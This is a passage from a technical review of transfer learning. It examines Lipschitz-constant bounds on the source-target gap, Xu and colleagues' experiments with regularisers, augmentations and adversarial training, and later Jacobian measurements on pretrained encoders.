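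The Lipschitz constant enters through a further proposition. Treat the error as a function of an input and its label together, and let L be the largest Lipschitz constant of this function over all allowed f and g. Then

d ≤ L·W1,

where W1 compares the joint distributions of inputs and labels. To see why, fix f and take the g that is best for the target. By the dual form of W1, its source loss exceeds its target loss by at most L·W1. The best g for the source does at least as well, so the lowest source loss exceeds the lowest target loss by at most L·W1. Exchanging the domains gives the other direction.

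This bound has no factor of 2 and no ω, because conflicts between source and target labels now increase W1. But L must also cover changes in the label. If the error is |g(f(x)) − y| and the distance between two examples is the input distance plus the label distance, L is the larger of C_f·C_g and 1, so reducing C_f·C_g below 1 does not tighten the bound further.

L is finite only if C_g is bounded over all the discriminators that fine-tuning may choose. If g may be any linear layer, capping C_f alone does not change d, because g can undo any rescaling of the features. To reduce d, regularisation must therefore exclude some features entirely, not just shrink them.

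### Robustness and transfer in a toy example

Xu and colleagues use a simple case to show that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. In this case, all inputs from both domains lie on a thin surface inside a larger space. Source and target loss depend only on the network's values on this surface, but an adversarial change can move an input off it.

Neither a lack of robustness nor a large global Lipschitz constant has to hurt transfer. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and the second is always 0 in both the source and target data. A network that outputs the correct source label plus 1,000 times the second coordinate makes no source errors, and the extra term does not change its target loss. But changing the second coordinate by 0.01 changes the output by 10, so the network is not robust, and its Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000.

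They then limit the average size of the network's output to c, with no fine-tuning. The best source model under this limit is the source label function, scaled down if necessary. The next table shows the result for a source whose label is always 1 and three possible targets.

| Target label | Limit c | Source loss | Target loss | Relative transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
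| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues prove that lowering c never raises the relative transfer loss, whatever the labels. Scaling the output down raises the source loss by some amount and changes the target loss by at most that amount, in either direction. The gap therefore cannot widen, but the target loss can rise, as it does when the target label is 2.

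Every model in the table outputs the same number for all inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. The limit c restricts the size of the output, not its slope, and the example gives no reason to attribute the result to the Lipschitz constant.

### Regularisers and augmentations on real images

Xu and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on a source dataset, froze the feature extractor f, and trained a new last layer on the target dataset for 40 epochs. They transferred from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers, and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues had found one of the largest gains from robustness in the ImageNet to CIFAR-10 transfer. Xu and colleagues measured robustness as source accuracy under an attack that changes each image by up to 0.25 in 20 steps.

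Their main measure of transfer is relative accuracy. It is the target accuracy minus the source accuracy, compared with the same difference for a network with standard training. They changed the source training in several ways, each at a range of strengths:

- **Last layer.** One method penalises the size of the last layer's weights, and a weaker penalty leaves them larger. Another fixes their size directly. Larger weights in g should lead training to a smaller f.
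- **Jacobian penalty.** This adds a multiple of the sum of the squared entries of f's Jacobian to the training loss.
- **Weight decay on f.** This penalises large weights in every layer but the last.
- **Noise and posterising.** The training images receive Gaussian noise, or fewer than the usual 8 bits per colour value.
- **Lower resolution.** For ImageNet only, the training images are shrunk and enlarged again, or blurred.

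| Change in source training | Relative accuracy | Robustness on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Larger last-layer weights | rose | fell |
| Stronger Jacobian penalty or weight decay on f | rose | fell significantly at high strengths |
| More noise, fewer bits | rose | rose at low strengths, then fell |
| Lower resolution | rose | fell |

The negative correlation between robustness and relative accuracy was clearest in the last-layer experiments, with a Pearson coefficient of around −0.9. The trends were similar under a stronger attack. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiments with a small convolutional network and a wide 50-layer residual network, leaving out settings where training did not converge. The Jacobian penalty needed too much memory for the wide network.

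Rotating or shifting the images had hardly any effect on transfer, as their theory predicts. The theory says that an augmentation acts as a regulariser if its changes are small and average out to zero. Take a network with one input, output h(x) and squared error, and add noise b with mean zero and variance σ². The output becomes roughly h(x) + h′(x)·b, and the average error becomes

(h(x) − y)² + σ²·h′(x)².

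Training on noisy images therefore approximates a penalty on squared slopes. The calculation does not apply when every image is shifted the same way, because such a shift does not average out.

Adversarial training has a similar link to the Jacobian. If a ball of radius ε around an input lies within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the largest change in the features over that ball is exactly ε times the Jacobian's spectral norm. Xu and colleagues use this to argue that adversarial training helps transfer because it regularises f, and that robustness is a by-product.

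### Gap, target accuracy and constant

The experiments support the claim that regularisation narrows the gap between source and target accuracy, but the measure used, relative accuracy, can rise just because source accuracy falls. For example, if a standard network scores 95 per cent on the source and 50 on the target, and a regularised one scores 85 and 47, the regularised network's relative accuracy is (47 − 85) − (50 − 95) = +7 points, although it is worse on both domains. Strong regularisation did reduce source accuracy in these experiments, so part of the narrowing comes from that reduction.

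The evidence that regularisation improves target accuracy is weaker but still favourable. Most of the regularisers and augmentations gave higher target accuracy than standard training, and some beat adversarial training, but strong Jacobian penalties lowered target accuracy. This fits the transfer bounds, in which a tighter limit on the Lipschitz constant reduces one term and raises others, so a moderate limit can be best. For adversarial training, Salman and colleagues' 12 collections are broader evidence than Xu and colleagues' two pairs, but a user needs target labels to find the best ε.

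No one has tested whether a smaller Lipschitz constant causes the improvement. Xu and colleagues report no constants for their trained networks. The Jacobian penalty comes closest to a test, but it penalises an average over training images, so the network can still be steep in a few regions, and it also lowers source accuracy. The lower-resolution experiments have a simpler explanation, which is that reducing the resolution makes ImageNet pictures resemble enlarged CIFAR pictures.

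In the last-layer experiments, transfer improved while the whole source network became more sensitive, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its larger norm. A smaller C_f could still have helped, because fine-tuning discards the source's g. But rescaling f alone cannot help if the new g can undo it. Either the features changed in other ways, or their scale affected how well 40 epochs of training with weight decay could fit the new layer. Measuring C_f and refitting the new layer after rescaling all features to the same size would distinguish these possibilities. On graph networks, the penalties of You and colleagues also improved accuracy somewhat, but C_f was not measured there either, so the same question remains open.

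### Measurements on pretrained extractors

More recent studies measure the sensitivity of pretrained networks, but none of those below compares a Lipschitz constant with transfer accuracy across a range of extractors. Zhu and colleagues computed the Jacobian's spectral norm for two pretrained graph models on datasets from several domains. For one model, the standard deviation across datasets was only 0.43, and the norm was 3.97 on a shopping graph with 144,000 nodes, lower than on a citation graph with 2,700 nodes. They take the low variation as a sign that the estimate is tight, but these values are lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, and they can agree and all be too low. They also say that fine-tuning can only regularise the model further, whereas Khromov and Singh saw constants grow during training.

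*Graph Transfer Learning via Shared Latent Geometry* (2026) estimates the constant in its transfer bound as 0.83 from Jacobians of the network's decoder and 1.10 from the outputs alone. The paper attributes the higher output-based estimate to variation between graph sizes and random seeds. Both estimates are 95th percentiles, so neither is a safe upper limit.

An encoder can also contract its inputs and still transfer badly. *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models* (2026) studies a pretrained encoder for Raman spectra, which chemists use to identify substances. Transfer was worst in the case where the encoder learned to bring a spectrum and its derivative closer together, with a deficit of 21.7 points and a negative result on all six datasets. The contraction need not have caused the deficit, because the derivative may have been an unsuitable input for this encoder.

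*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) includes a control that the experiments on transfer lack. It penalises the Jacobian of the encoder (f) and tracks C_g, the Lipschitz constant of the final layers (g). C_g was about 1.40 with and without the penalty, and the two values differed by less than 0.1 per cent at every epoch, so a change in C_g cannot explain the improvement. The improvement was in a measure of the network's geometry, not in transfer accuracy.

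The effective rank of the Jacobian may also be a better property to compare than its size. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses this measure, which is roughly the number of input directions to which an encoder responds strongly. Rescaling the features does not change the effective rank, so it avoids the scaling problem described above.

Robustness seems to carry over to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports strong correlations between a pretrained network's vulnerability on ImageNet and its vulnerability after a new linear layer is trained for another task. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, in a simplified model, that adversarial pretraining can give features that stay robust even if later training is not adversarial. Both results concern accuracy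 under attack, which can rise while ordinary target accuracy falls.

Jacobian penalties and measurements also rely on the Jacobian describing the network over useful distances. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, tested this on seven image encoders and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They moved each picture in random directions and recorded the distance at which the change in features differed from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10 per cent. The median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is the smallest step in an 8-bit pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the pixel range is about 2.6 grey levels, at least eight times as far. The calculation that turns noise into a slope penalty is therefore doubtful at that strength, although training with noise may make a network more nearly linear.

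The Jacobian predicts a change 130 to 220 times as large along the steepest direction as along a random one. But the prediction along the steepest direction fails at an even smaller distance, beyond which the features move less than predicted. Because two different photographs are many grey levels apart, a Jacobian norm measured at a source image can greatly overstate how far the features move between that image and a target image, even though the norm is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.
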